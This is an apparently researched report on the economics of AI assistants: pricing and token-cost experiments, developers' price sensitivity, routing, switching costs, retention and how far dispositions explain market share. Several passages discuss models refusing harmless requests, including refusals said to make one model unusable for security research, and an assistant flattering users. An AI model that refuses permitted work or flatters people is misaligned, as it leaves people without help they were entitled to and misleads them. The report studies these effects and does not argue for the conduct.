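Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. Agents paid only for wrong answers in the accuracy market, at 500 units each, and only for output tokens in the token market, at one unit each. An agent went bankrupt when its balance fell below zero, and the researchers replaced it with one that used a reworded prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. They ran each market ten times.

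They also ran a neutral condition ten times, with no payments or bankruptcies. Each round, they replaced two random agents with reworded copies of randomly chosen ones.

| Condition | Accuracy, first round to last | Tokens per answer, first round to last |
|---|---|---|
| Paying for accuracy | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charging for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

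The markets diverged because of their payment rules. An agent broke even at 80% accuracy in the accuracy market and at 100 tokens per answer in the token market. In both markets, the average agent lost more than 200 units in the first round, so most prompts were heading for bankruptcy. Prompts that asked for step-by-step working survived in the accuracy market, while prompts such as "You are a silent calculator" did better in the token market. The researchers had turned off Claude's separate reasoning mode, so an agent that wrote less also calculated less. The agents never learned the rules and got no feedback.

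In the neutral condition, where prompts were reworded without selection, accuracy and length both rose. This suggests that Claude tends to make prompts more elaborate when it rewrites them, although neither change was statistically significant. The collapse in the token market went in the opposite direction, so selection probably caused it. Selection also explains part of the accuracy gain in the accuracy market, but it may not explain the longer answers there, since the agents' final token use was not significantly higher than in the neutral condition.

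The simulation can't show whether real customers drop wordy models, because its bankruptcy rule forces expensive agents out. Agents in its token market also earn money for wrong answers, so it represents customers who never check what they buy. A company that noticed 90% of its sums were wrong would soon change supplier. Pilgrim and colleagues tested one model on one kind of task, and suggest a market that prices both accuracy and tokens as a next step, which would be closer to the choice most developers face.

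### Do developers buy more when prices fall?

In December 2025, a16z and OpenRouter published a study of more than 100 trillion tokens of real use. The researchers could see which model handled each request, when, and how many tokens it used, but not the text. For the 13 months ending in November 2025, they calculated what users actually paid per million tokens for each model, combining input and output and allowing for discounts on repeated prompts. They compared this price with each model's total use.

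A 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use, and the study concludes that developers are not very sensitive to price.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because better models tend to cost more and also get used more. Suppose a strong model costs $2 per million tokens, a weaker one costs $1, and each handles 100 billion tokens a week. Comparing the two would suggest that price has no effect, but the strong model's use might double if its price were halved. In the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost 13 times as much per token as Gemini 2.0 Flash and handled about one and a half times as many tokens, but its high price is unlikely to be what attracted people.

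Demirer and colleagues, who also used OpenRouter data, reduced this problem by comparing companies that host the same open-weight model at different prices. Before they allowed for differences between models, a 10% lower price went with about 6% more use. When they compared only hosts of the same model on the same day, and allowed for lasting differences between hosts, it went with about 12% more use.

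The 12% probably overstates how readily developers would switch models. Moving to a different host of the same model changes the answers little, whereas a new model may need new prompts and tests. OpenRouter's software also chooses the host for some customers, partly on price, so some of the response to price is automatic. Demirer and colleagues call the estimates preliminary. They also found that a 10% longer delay before the first token went with only about 1% less use.

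Neither study measured the effect of wordiness. Both used the price per token rather than the cost of a finished task, and both measured use in tokens, which makes a wordy model look more popular. If a model starts writing twice as much per request and loses a quarter of its requests, its output tokens still rise by 50%. A better test would be to find a model that became much wordier at the same price per token and check whether its requests fell compared with similar models. Researchers could try this with the request counts that OpenRouter publishes.

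Overall, there is little sign that slow thinking drove developers away in 2025. Reasoning models handled a negligible share of OpenRouter's tokens early in the year and more than half by the end, according to a16z. Hidden reasoning tokens inflate this share, but probably not by much, since most tokens on OpenRouter are input. Some of the growth came from promotions. Grok Code Fast 1, a reasoning model for programmers, was free in some coding apps and took a large share within a week of its August launch. Demirer and colleagues found no change in the trends of the other leading models at the time, so Grok Code Fast 1 seems to have added to total use rather than taken use from them.

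Developers were also willing to pay more for closed models. Nagle and Yue (2025) found that closed models cost about six times as much as open ones on average but still handled most of OpenRouter's tokens. Cheap Chinese models took over much of that traffic in 2026, which suggests price matters more once cheaper models are good enough.

### Using the expensive model less

A developer who finds a model too expensive can keep using it for harder requests and send the easy ones to a cheaper model. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) argues that small models match the best ones on simple tasks, such as sorting messages or extracting names, and that most requests in real applications are fairly easy.

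In the earlier example, suppose a developer sends 80% of requests to the model that costs $0.004 per answer and 20% to the slow-thinking one that costs $0.052. The average cost per answer falls from $0.052 to $0.0136, a saving of 74%. The developer still uses the slow-thinking model, but for only a fifth of requests. That model still writes 76% of the output tokens, so a measure based on tokens would show it well ahead.

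Developers can also save money by changing hosts. Li, He and colleagues (2026) calculated in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* that choosing among suitable hosts for Qwen3-32B would have cost 37.8% less than buying directly from the official service. They caution that this doesn't prove the cheaper hosts' answers were as good.

Most companies were not dividing their work this way in mid-2025. Demirer and colleagues found that more than half of the firms using models through Microsoft's Azure cloud used only one in a given month. Most of the others used one model for over 90% of their work. These firms may have had too little to gain from routing, or their staff may not have had time to set it up.

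### Who pays for the tokens?

The Toulouse School of Economics paper *How should AI be priced?* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google charge developers a fixed price per token, with no subscription fee or volume discount. Developers therefore pay for every extra word. A consumer on a flat subscription pays the same however much the model writes, so the company that runs the assistant bears the cost of longer answers.

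OpenAI designed GPT-5 in ChatGPT to send harder questions to a slow reasoning model automatically. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, Altman said that this raised the use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among ChatGPT Plus subscribers.

If those percentages were shares of messages, a Plus subscriber who sent 300 messages a month would have cost about $2.20 a month to serve before the change and $4.70 after it, at the prices in the earlier example. OpenAI's own costs are probably lower than its developer prices, but subscribers pay the same fee however much they cost to serve.

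On 11 December 2025 OpenAI stopped automatically switching free users and subscribers to ChatGPT Go, a cheaper plan, to reasoning models. Their default became GPT-5.2 Instant, which Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* describes as the company's cheapest model. The Decoder cites a source saying the switching had reduced the number of daily users, because reasoning models can take minutes to answer.

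That is the most direct evidence that slow thinking drives users away from an assistant, but it comes from one unnamed person. OpenAI also had a financial reason to make the change. GPT-5's colder manner and strong competition could also have driven users away from ChatGPT that autumn, so the effect of waiting times is hard to isolate. A randomised test could measure that effect by giving two groups the same answers and delaying one group's by a minute. Cutting the reasoning to shorten the wait is also risky, as the complaints about Claude Code in March 2026 showed.

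Some subscriptions pass part of the cost back to the user. Copilot subscribers get a monthly budget of "compute points" to spend across models, and can go over it for a fixed price per request. A subscriber who runs out before the end of the month has a reason to choose models that use fewer points, even if she never sees a price per token.

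## How far do switching costs protect a model people dislike?

Switching costs slow the loss of users from a disliked model but don't prevent it. If only a few in every hundred users reconsider their choice each month, a model can keep most of its share for a year after people stop preferring it. Switching costs protect it less among developers who buy through a marketplace, and not at all among new users, who have no assistant to switch from.

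### What it costs to move

A switching cost is whatever a user loses in time, data, habit or money by moving to another model. In the exposure formula, these costs largely determine M, the fraction of affected users who are free to leave.

| Cost | Who bears it | Did it fall in 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Saved chats and the assistant's memory of the user | Mostly consumers | Yes, through import tools |
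| Habits, and prompts that suit one model | Anyone who uses a model often | Slightly, since users can copy written instructions across |
| Code, connected tools and permissions | Developers | Perhaps, as coding agents do more of the work |
| Contracts and staff training | Companies | No clear sign |
| Defaults and bundles, such as an assistant built into a phone | Consumers and office staff | Probably not, and it may have risen for Gemini users |

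A developer's switching costs can depend directly on a model's dispositions. Taboga counts among these costs the prompt libraries and in-house tests a company has tuned to one model's behaviour. A team that has spent months writing instructions to stop a model flattering customers would have to start again with a model that has different habits. The work a team has done to cope with a disposition it dislikes can therefore become a reason to keep the model.

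Large organisations can be very slow to move, as the Pentagon was with Claude.

Consumers' switching costs fell the most in 2026. For someone leaving ChatGPT, the main difficulty is moving the context it has saved about them, according to Engadget's *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information*. A blogger tried Anthropic's import tool on 1 March in *Trying Out Claude's Import Tool* (2026). The user gives the old assistant a prompt asking for everything it has stored, then pastes the reply into Claude. On 26 March, Sanglaji (2026), a Google product manager, announced a similar tool for Gemini in *Make the switch* that also accepts a user's full chat history as a ZIP file.

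Both tools have limits. Anthropic warns in *Import and export your memory from Claude* that imports are experimental and may not always work. Claude's memory focuses on work-related topics, so it may not keep personal details. Google's tool did not support business accounts or under-18s, and at launch was unavailable in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland.

The tools therefore help people who use an assistant for work more than people who treat it as a friend. A list of facts can't carry over the kind of attachment some people had to GPT-4o. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025), a theoretical paper, argues that when an assistant's memory holds intimate disclosures, leaving is hard psychologically as well as practically.

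People can also use Anthropic's prompt to get their instructions about tone, format and style from the old assistant. Someone who has taught ChatGPT to be blunt can bring that preference to Claude. They lose less by switching, but may also notice less difference between the two models.

Some switching costs are harder to remove. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that AI agents will take over the work of migration, such as moving data and testing new connections, so lasting lock-in would come only from context that people can't export or from partners who refuse to move. Bundled products can create context that people can't export. Gemini, for example, can draw on a user's Gmail, Photos and Search history with permission, and copying Gemini's memories into a rival doesn't copy that access. Google has therefore given people more to lose by leaving Gemini, even as it has made Gemini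 easier to join.

### How quickly does a disliked model lose share?

A simple formula shows how switching costs slow a change in market share:

next month's share = (1 − r) · this month's share + r · fresh share

Here r is the fraction of users who reconsider their choice in a given month, and the fresh share is the share the model would get if everyone chose again from scratch. High switching costs lower r.

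Suppose a model has 60% of the market today but would get only 50% if everyone chose again, and 5% of users reconsider each month. Its share falls to 59.5% after one month and about 57% after six, and takes more than 13 months to reach 55%. If 20% of users reconsidered each month, its share would fall to about 53% in six months.

Switching costs give the developer time to fix the problem, but they also slow the recovery. Suppose the developer corrects the behaviour after six months, and the fresh share returns to 60%. Six months later the model has only about 58%, because the people who left now face switching costs too.

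The formula leaves out people who are choosing an assistant for the first time. The market for chatbot apps grew by 152% in the year to January 2026, according to *Gen AI Chatbots* (Blacker, 2026). If a market of 100 people grows that much, and half of the 152 newcomers pick our model, its share falls from 60% to 54% even though none of its existing users leave. That is a bigger drop than a year of switching produced in the first example.

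Something similar happened on OpenRouter, where the main American laboratories' closed models lost most of their share of traffic even though their traffic kept growing. Taboga takes the fall in share as a sign that customers' loyalty isn't permanent. But new customers and new kinds of work going to other models could have caused the fall without any existing customers leaving.

ChatGPT's share of daily app users in the United States fell from 57% to 42% in the six months to February 2026, according to Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026). If r were 5%, as in the example, a fall that fast would require fewer than 1% of the people choosing afresh to have picked ChatGPT. If r were 20%, 37% of them would have picked it, which is more believable. The higher rate probably includes many newcomers as well as people who switched.

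### Do developers stay with a model?

Developers who use OpenRouter reach every model through the same API, so their switching costs should be among the lowest in the market. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, used daily figures for 249 models on the site between January and April 2025 to study the arrival of three new ones. Use of each new model jumped and then settled within a few weeks.

When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, clearly fell, but use of rival companies' models did not. The two Gemini models in the study seemed to add to total use without reducing use of other models. Fast adoption of a new model therefore doesn't show that developers readily switch companies.

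Fradkin also found that some demand persisted despite the apparent ease of switching. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million tokens and scored 60.4% on a coding benchmark, while Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored 72.9%, yet Claude remained more popular. Fradkin suggests that Claude may have qualities that the benchmark doesn't measure, including better "vibes", that customers may trust the brand, or that some coding tools may work better with Claude.

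Only the last of these is clearly a switching cost. If developers stayed because they liked how Claude behaved, Claude didn't need switching costs to keep them. The comparison also covered a very short period, because Gemini 2.5 Pro reached OpenRouter only about two weeks before the data ended, at first in a free version with usage limits.

The OpenRouter study by a16z followed developers for longer. It grouped users by the month they started using a model and counted how many were active in later months. About 40% of the people who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or with Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still active five months later. This is equivalent to a steady loss of about 17% of remaining users each month. Those who started later left much faster.

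The study's explanation is that some customers had a task no earlier model could do. When a new model could do it, they built their systems around that model and had little reason to change. Gemini 2.0 Flash seems to have lacked such customers. Fradkin found that it quickly overtook comparable models, but a16z found that none of its groups of users stayed for long. A cheap, popular model can therefore be easy to leave.

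Some people who left also came back. Activity among those who started using DeepSeek's R1 in April 2025 rose again around the third month. The study suggests that they had tried other models and found R1 better for their work, but it had no data on their reasons. Some may have been between projects, but either way returning was easy.

Tunguz (2026), an investor, compares these figures with retention for other products. He puts five-month retention at about 90% for business software, a figure he admits is generous, and closer to 80% for Facebook and Instagram. The comparison understates how well AI companies keep their customers, because the OpenRouter study tracked individual models. A developer who moved from Claude 4 Sonnet to Anthropic's next model would count as lost, even though Anthropic had kept the customer.

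### Do subscribers stay with ChatGPT?

The best evidence on paying consumers comes from YipitData, which analyses emailed receipts from a panel of Americans. Its *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* followed people who were paying for ChatGPT at the end of December 2025. Six months later, 72.5% of the 2,439 who had also been paying for Claude were still ChatGPT subscribers, compared with 80.4% of the 40,857 who had not.

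If the losses were steady, these figures mean that ChatGPT lost 3.6% of the first group each month and 5.2% of the second. More people than that must have reconsidered, since some would have thought about leaving and stayed. If half of those who reconsidered stayed, a monthly loss of 3.6% would mean that about 7% reconsidered each month. That is close to the 5% in the example, so the formula's slow decline may describe subscribers better than it describes the whole app market.

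Among people who had paid for both, 24.7% kept only Claude and 5.0% kept only ChatGPT. About two-thirds still paid for both.

The groups are large enough that the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but it doesn't show that paying for Claude caused people to leave ChatGPT. People who already disliked ChatGPT had more reason to try Claude, and the boycott and several new Claude releases happened during the same six months. YipitData counts some subscriptions as active for up to 400 days unless it sees a cancellation, so the true retention rates may be lower. Its panel also somewhat overrepresents men and higher earners.

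People who use an assistant heavily seem less likely to leave. Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026) brief for July reports that Grok's daily users in the United States had fallen by 28.2% since April, while the proportion who used it very often had grown. Apptopia concludes that casual users were the ones leaving. Switching costs that build up with use could explain this, although heavy users may also stay because they like Grok more.

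### Using more than one assistant

Fewer people use more than one chatbot app than it first appeared. Blacker estimated that about one in five users had at least two apps, but that included anyone who had opened a second app even once. Apptopia later counted only apps that a person opened at least five times in a month. By that measure, 86% of Americans who used chatbot apps in the second quarter of 2026 used one, 11% used two and 3% used three or more. The figures cover phone apps, so they miss people who use one assistant on their phone and another on a computer at work.

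We can't tell from this whether the 86% are satisfied or find it too hard to switch. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) tries to find out by asking people which tasks they send to a second platform and what they would use instead. It also examines why people who say they value privacy don't act on it, and finds that not knowing a platform's training policy explains this better than indifference does. Some people may therefore stay with an assistant whose conduct they would dislike if they knew about it, and making it easier to switch wouldn't change that.

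Using several assistants at once (multihoming) can hurt a disliked model because it makes leaving easier. Someone who already pays for Claude and knows how it works can cancel ChatGPT without learning a new tool. This may partly explain why YipitData's double subscribers left ChatGPT more often. Multihoming helps whichever assistant they prefer, which in this case was usually Claude.

Multihoming, or using more than one assistant, can also protect a disliked model, because users can send refused requests elsewhere without leaving. Suppose a woman makes 100 requests a month and her main assistant refuses three. If she sends those three to a second assistant, the first loses 3% of her requests but keeps her as a weekly user. Without a second assistant, she might put up with the refusals or leave. If the chance of her leaving were one in ten, the expected loss would be ten requests a month instead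 of three.

Moving a single conversation has also become easier. TechRadar's *Claude hit me with a usage limit* describes ThreadPort, a browser extension that copies an open chat from ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini into either of the others within seconds. The reviewer suggests using it when a free Claude account reaches its limit, but it would work equally well after a refusal. Similarly, Fradkin notes that OpenRouter lets developers name a fallback model for certain circumstances.

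Trying a second app doesn't usually reduce use of the first. Of the four groups Apptopia studied, only ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude used their original app less. Claude users who added ChatGPT, and Grok users who added ChatGPT or Claude, spent more time in their original app over the next 30 days than before.

When users quietly send refused requests elsewhere, the developer may not notice that its refusals are a problem, because its weekly user count stays the same and its requests may fall only slightly. A user who can't easily leave has a reason to complain. Wu cites the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between exit (leaving) and voice (protesting). High switching costs could therefore make a company more likely to hear about an unpopular disposition, while reducing what it loses by ignoring the complaints.

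## How much of market share do dispositions explain beyond capability and price?

Nobody seems to have measured this. The closest study of real use accounts for price and quality but does not measure how models behave, and the surveys of why people choose an assistant rely on the reasons people report. Better models and wider distribution explain the largest recent changes in consumer market share more easily than dispositions do, but dispositions could matter a lot for particular kinds of use.

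### The ideal test

A researcher would record the market share of every assistant and relate it to capability, price, distribution and a measured disposition. In a standard discrete choice model, the equation would be

ln(s_j / s_0) = β · capability_j − α · price_j + γ · distribution_j + δ · disposition_j + ξ_j

Here s_j is the share of people who choose assistant j, and s_0 is the share who choose none. Distribution could be measured by the number of phones that come with the assistant installed. ξ_j stands for everything the researcher didn't measure, such as brand appeal. δ is the effect of the disposition when capability, price and distribution stay the same.

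Suppose δ has an invented value of −0.02 for each percentage point of requests an assistant refuses. An assistant that refuses five percentage points more of its requests than an otherwise identical rival would then have a share about 10% smaller than the rival's.

Estimating δ also requires an event that changes a disposition and nothing else. OpenAI came close in April 2025, when it changed GPT-4o's system prompt to reduce flattery. But it began restoring an older version of the model the next day, too soon to see whether the prompt change affected how much people used ChatGPT.

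### Why the test is hard to run

There are few companies to compare. With eight assistants, a researcher who estimates the four effects and a constant has only three observations left to check whether the equation fits. Following the assistants for many weeks adds observations but little information if their dispositions rarely change.

A release that changes a model's dispositions usually changes its capabilities too, as the flattering version of GPT-4o did, so the equation can't separate their effects.

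Developers also copy one another. If a warm assistant gains share and its rivals soon become as warm, differences in warmth will explain almost none of the differences in share, however much users like warmth.

Losing users may also lead a developer to change a model's dispositions. OpenAI made its models warmer after managers decided that GPT-5's coldness was reducing use. A researcher who compared warmth with growth soon afterwards might find a warm model growing slowly and wrongly conclude that warmth drives people away.

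AI companies keep their usage records private. Outsiders have to rely on estimates from app trackers, which disagree widely, or on data from marketplaces that handle only part of the traffic.

### The nearest attempt

*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026) fitted an equation of this kind to developers' use of 53 models from 11 companies over 27 weeks, from August 2025 to February 2026. The equation accounted for a model's price, its score on Chatbot Arena, whether its weights were open, and whether it was the latest in its series, but not for any disposition.

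Even the effect of price was hard to estimate, because most models kept their launch price. Changes in each model's price made up only 0.02% of the variation in prices. Lisk therefore grouped each company's models into flagship, balanced and value tiers. This gave 20 products, whose average prices changed as models were added or withdrawn and customers switched between them. A researcher studying dispositions would face the same problem with any trait that stays fixed after release.

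Lisk found that open-weight models compete mostly with other open-weight models, as closed models do with other closed models. When one product's price rose by 10%, its own use fell by about 8%, use of another product of the same type rose by about 1.3% on average, and use of a product of the other type rose by less than 0.1%. The 8% figure assumes that OpenRouter handles half of the relevant market, and it rises to 11% if OpenRouter handles two-thirds. The split between open and closed models is less sensitive to moderate changes in this assumption.

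Demirer and colleagues found that open models were about 90% cheaper than closed models with the same score on an intelligence index, yet consistently handled less than 30% of OpenRouter's tokens in 2025. Something besides price and measured intelligence kept customers with closed models. The models' behaviour may have been part of the reason, but so may their reliability, how well they worked with coding tools, or skills that the index missed. Chinese open models grew rapidly on OpenRouter in 2026, so customers' attachment to closed models had limits.

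Adding a refusal rate to Lisk's equation wouldn't fully measure the effect of refusals. Arena voters punish refusals heavily, so a model that refuses often already has a lower quality score, and part of the harm from refusals would be counted as an effect of low quality. Graded tests have a similar flaw if they count refusals as wrong answers.

Kireyev and Vitorino did estimate how refusals change market shares, but their Arena votes leave out price and distribution.

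### What people say made them choose

*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* reports a June 2026 survey of 1,999 American adults who use AI assistants, conducted by Jennifer Zou of the company Profound. Zou weighted the answers to match the age and education of AI users nationally. She counted an assistant as someone's main one if they used it for most of the kinds of task they brought to AI.

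| Assistant | Used in the past month | Main assistant | Users with a paid plan | Paying users who pay for it themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 85.7% | 58.2% | 32% | 79% |
| Gemini | 77.4% | 25.4% | 18% | 66% |
| Copilot | 35.0% | 4.1% | 28% | 28% |
| Claude | 34.1% | 7.0% | 34% | 67% |
| Meta AI | 20.5% | 0.6% | – | – |
| Grok | 19.9% | 1.8% | 21% | 87% |

Trust in particular assistants doesn't match these shares. Among people who ranked both assistants in a pair, 59% trusted Claude more than ChatGPT and 66% trusted it more than Gemini. Claude would be far more popular if trust decided which assistant people relied on. General trust in AI can't explain the differences either, because users of all the major assistants were about equally likely to trust AI (35% to 37%).

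Claude's reputation is weaker among people who haven't used it. Of those who had heard of Claude but didn't use it, 41% put it among the three assistants they trusted most, compared with 76% of its users. For ChatGPT, the figure was 54% among non-users and about 78% among users. Zou concludes that newer companies have to earn trust through use. But people who already trusted Claude may have been more likely to try it, and Zou acknowledges that a single survey can't separate the two explanations.

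Who pays also affects how to read these shares. Most of Copilot's paying users have a plan from an employer or school, so their use partly reflects an organisation's choice. Most people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude or Grok spend their own money, so their use probably depends more on their own preferences.

Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, asked people why they had adopted each assistant. They collected 388 responses in late 2025, mainly through Reddit and professional networks, and based the comparisons between assistants on 237 of them. People rated the importance of nine possible reasons from 1 to 5.

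| Assistant | Reason with the highest average rating | Rating | People who rated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Design of the interface | 4.06 | 139 |
| DeepSeek | Recommendations from others | 4.02 | 41 |
| Claude | Suitability for work tasks | 3.84 | 45 |
| Grok | Content policy | 3.69 | 26 |

Grok is the only one of the four whose users' top reason was clearly about a disposition, since content policy concerns what a model will and won't write. With 26 people, the true average could plausibly lie between 3.2 and 4.2. Grok's users rated their satisfaction at 3.50 out of 5, compared with 3.78 to 3.80 for users of Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek. A permissive policy may attract some people without making them especially satisfied.

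Dispositions came up more in complaints. Awan and colleagues asked what people found most frustrating about chat models and got 170 answers. Invented facts came up in 22%, censorship in 15%, wordiness in 8% and sycophancy in 3%. The last three account for at most about a quarter of the complaints. Sycophancy may be mentioned rarely partly because users often don't notice it.

In this sample, 82% of people used at least two assistants, a far higher share than Apptopia found among Americans who use chatbot apps. Enthusiasts who try many assistants are more likely to notice differences in behaviour, so the survey probably overstates how much dispositions matter to ordinary users.

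Awan and colleagues also found signs of habit. People whose first assistant was ChatGPT rated their satisfaction with it at 4.16, while people who had come to it from another assistant rated theirs at 2.82. The two groups may have wanted different things from the start. But if first experiences set people's expectations, a model with an early lead will keep users for a reason that researchers could mistake for a preference for its behaviour.

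### Putting a price on a disposition

In a choice experiment, people choose between invented products whose features vary at random, so capabilities and dispositions don't change together. Zou asked each person six times to choose one of two subscription plans or neither. The plans differed in monthly price, whether staff might read conversations, whether the company trained its models on them, and whether answers included sponsored content. Dividing a feature's effect on people's choices by the effect of a one-dollar price difference gives the feature's value in dollars.

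| Feature | What people would pay per month to avoid it |
|---|---|
| People reviewing conversations | $11.20 |
| Sponsored answers | $6.46 |
| Training on conversations | $2.97 |

People would pay $15.24 a month to avoid human reviewers when the task was highly sensitive, compared with $9.45 when it wasn't sensitive at all. They still gave price as their reason more often than anything else, for 38% of their choices.

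Human review and training are company policies, and sponsored content is a business decision, so these figures don't give the price of a model's dispositions. Nobody seems to have published a similar price for political neutrality or fewer refusals in chat assistants. The design could easily include them, for example by describing one plan's assistant as declining one harmless request in 50 and another's as declining one in 500.

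Stated choices may exaggerate what people would really pay. *PRISM-X* (2026), a set of experiments on fine-tuning models to suit individual users, used real money. Participants talked to four assistants and bid the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each. The researchers then picked one assistant at random. Only participants whose bid at least matched the cost of providing it got access, and they paid that cost. Because a bid couldn't change the price, people had no reason to bid more or less than they thought the subscription was worth.

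If researchers used this method on assistants that differed only in one disposition, the difference in bids would measure how much people value that disposition. Suppose someone bid $5 a week for an assistant that rarely refused and $4.50 for an otherwise identical one that refused more. The extra refusals would lower the assistant's value to that person by 50 cents a week. The developer might still keep her as a customer, because avoiding the trouble of moving her saved work to a rival could be worth more to her than 50 cents a week.

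### How opinion moves after a release

*Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) draws on 668,063 posts from 20 Reddit communities between October 2022 and December 2025. A language model identified which AI model each post was about and whether the post was positive, neutral or negative. Its labels agreed fairly well with human readers' labels on a test sample. The researchers compared posts about each company's models before and after a release.

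| Release | Change in share of positive posts | Change in share of negative posts | Subjects that people raised more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | +5.3 points | −10.5 points | Programming with Claude Code |
| Grok 3 | +4.2 points | +8.0 points | Unmet expectations, Grok's personality, Elon Musk |
| GPT-5 | −3.5 points | +10.3 points | The loss of GPT-4o, lower quality |
| DeepSeek R1 | −8.1 points | +16.0 points | Errors and outages, censorship |

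Dispositions played a part in several of these reactions, but always alongside other factors. People who complained about GPT-5, as in the #Keep4o protest, cited both attachment to GPT-4o and problems at work. Claude 4 was well received in large part because Claude Code launched publicly at the same time. People criticised DeepSeek's censorship, but most of the negative posts came from users who couldn't get the service to work because demand was so high.

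Opinion on Reddit is also a poor guide to use. In *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future*, Cohen, Hage-Youssef and colleagues used estimates from the app tracker Sensor Tower to compare daily users in the 30 days before and after major releases. ChatGPT's daily users grew by 5.0% after GPT-5, the OpenAI release with the worst reception on Reddit. DeepSeek was received badly because it could not keep up with demand. Google's models attracted steadily more negative posts over three years, while Gemini was gaining users.

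Dislike of GPT-5's manner may still have slowed ChatGPT's growth. Daily users had grown by 26.3% after the release of o1-preview in September 2024, but they grew by less after GPT-5. Cohen and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to the difficulty of growing a product that already has hundreds of millions of users. These figures aren't enough to separate the two effects.

### Distribution, bundling and better models

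Nolan reports Apptopia figures in which ChatGPT's share of chatbot app use fell 23.8 points in a year to 45.3% in January 2026, while Gemini's rose 10.5 points to 25.2%. Cohen and colleagues, who count daily app users worldwide, put ChatGPT's share much higher, at 78.5% in December 2025, and Gemini's at 12.5%.

The gap is probably due to geography. Apptopia's figure for January 2026 is close to its 42% for the United States in February, so the January figure may cover only Americans. Epoch AI notes that India has more than twice as many ChatGPT users as the United States. The trackers may also count users differently. Both series show that ChatGPT lost share, but an estimate of how much dispositions contributed would depend heavily on which one the researcher used.

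Distribution clearly helps Gemini. Google can offer it through Android phones, its search engine, its browser and its office software, and 87.4% of Gemini's app users are on Android. Meta has built its assistant into WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram, and claims a billion monthly users for it.

Bundling seems better at getting people to try an assistant than at getting them to rely on it. In Zou's survey, a fifth of AI users had used Meta AI in the past month, but only 0.6% made it their main assistant. About two-thirds of ChatGPT's users relied on it for most of their types of tasks, compared with a third of Gemini's. Cohen and colleagues found that 43.5% of ChatGPT's monthly app users opened it on a given day, while 17% of Gemini's did.

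Gemini's share rose in 2025, and the timing fits new capabilities better than distribution. Google already owned Android and the most popular search engine, so distribution would explain the rise only if Google had promoted Gemini harder that year. When Google released its image generator Nano Banana in August 2025, downloads of Gemini rose by 373%. Epoch AI reports that Gemini's monthly users grew by about 30% between August and November, compared with 5% for ChatGPT. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, credited the Gemini 3 model with helping growth when he announced that monthly users had risen from 650 million to 750 million in a quarter.

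Much of the change in market share may have happened without anyone leaving ChatGPT. Cohen and colleagues tracked 15 major releases by six companies, and the total number of daily users grew around every one, by an average of 13.7% in 30 days. They conclude that releases enlarge the market and take few users from rivals. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a market that grows in most months will grow around almost any date, and some of the 30-day periods overlapped. But ChatGPT's daily users more than tripled over the period they studied, even as its worldwide share fell by about ten points.

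By comparison, the losses that researchers can link to dispositions are small. Even by the generous estimate, withdrawing GPT-4o lost ChatGPT only 0.3% of its users. Dispositions could have contributed more to the fall in ChatGPT's share by influencing newcomers, who may choose an assistant because friends recommend it for its manner, but none of the app data show why newcomers chose as they did.

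### Small overall, large in a niche

A disposition can strongly affect which model one group uses but barely change the model's overall market share. The change in overall share is the group's share of all use multiplied by the change in the model's share within that group. Suppose companionship makes up 5% of all use, and a colder manner cuts an assistant's share of that use from 60% to 30%. The assistant loses half of its companionship use but only 1.5 points of total market share.

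Dispositions are most likely to have large effects in companionship and role-play. Role-play made up about 15% of recent tokens on OpenRouter in Demirer and colleagues' data, and the models that dominated it were much less capable than those that dominated programming. Role-play customers evidently weren't choosing the most intelligent model. They may have wanted a low price, fewer refusals or a more convincing character, and the token counts don't distinguish these. In Zou's survey, distrust was the main reason for not using AI for companionship, while cost was the main reason for not using it for coding. A disposition that affects trust could therefore matter more to people looking for company than to programmers.

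Claude Fable 5's refusals could also make it unusable for security research, and refusals were part of the Pentagon's case against Claude. But government contracts were a tiny part of Anthropic's revenue, and security researchers are probably a small part of the market.

The size of a niche also depends on whether it is measured in users or revenue. Claude had about 0.5% of daily app users worldwide in December 2025, according to Cohen and colleagues, but its mobile app earned 61% more than Gemini's, and more than 40 times as much per user. A disposition that attracts a few people who pay a lot will barely change a developer's share of users but could greatly increase its share of revenue.

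Most of Claude's advantage with paying users may come from its skill at particular work. Zou found that Claude was the main assistant for 33% of people's coding, close to ChatGPT's 39%, although only 7% of people relied on it overall. Cohen and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's willingness to refuse some uses of its models also strengthens its brand among professionals, but they are uncertain whether this attracts more customers than it repels.
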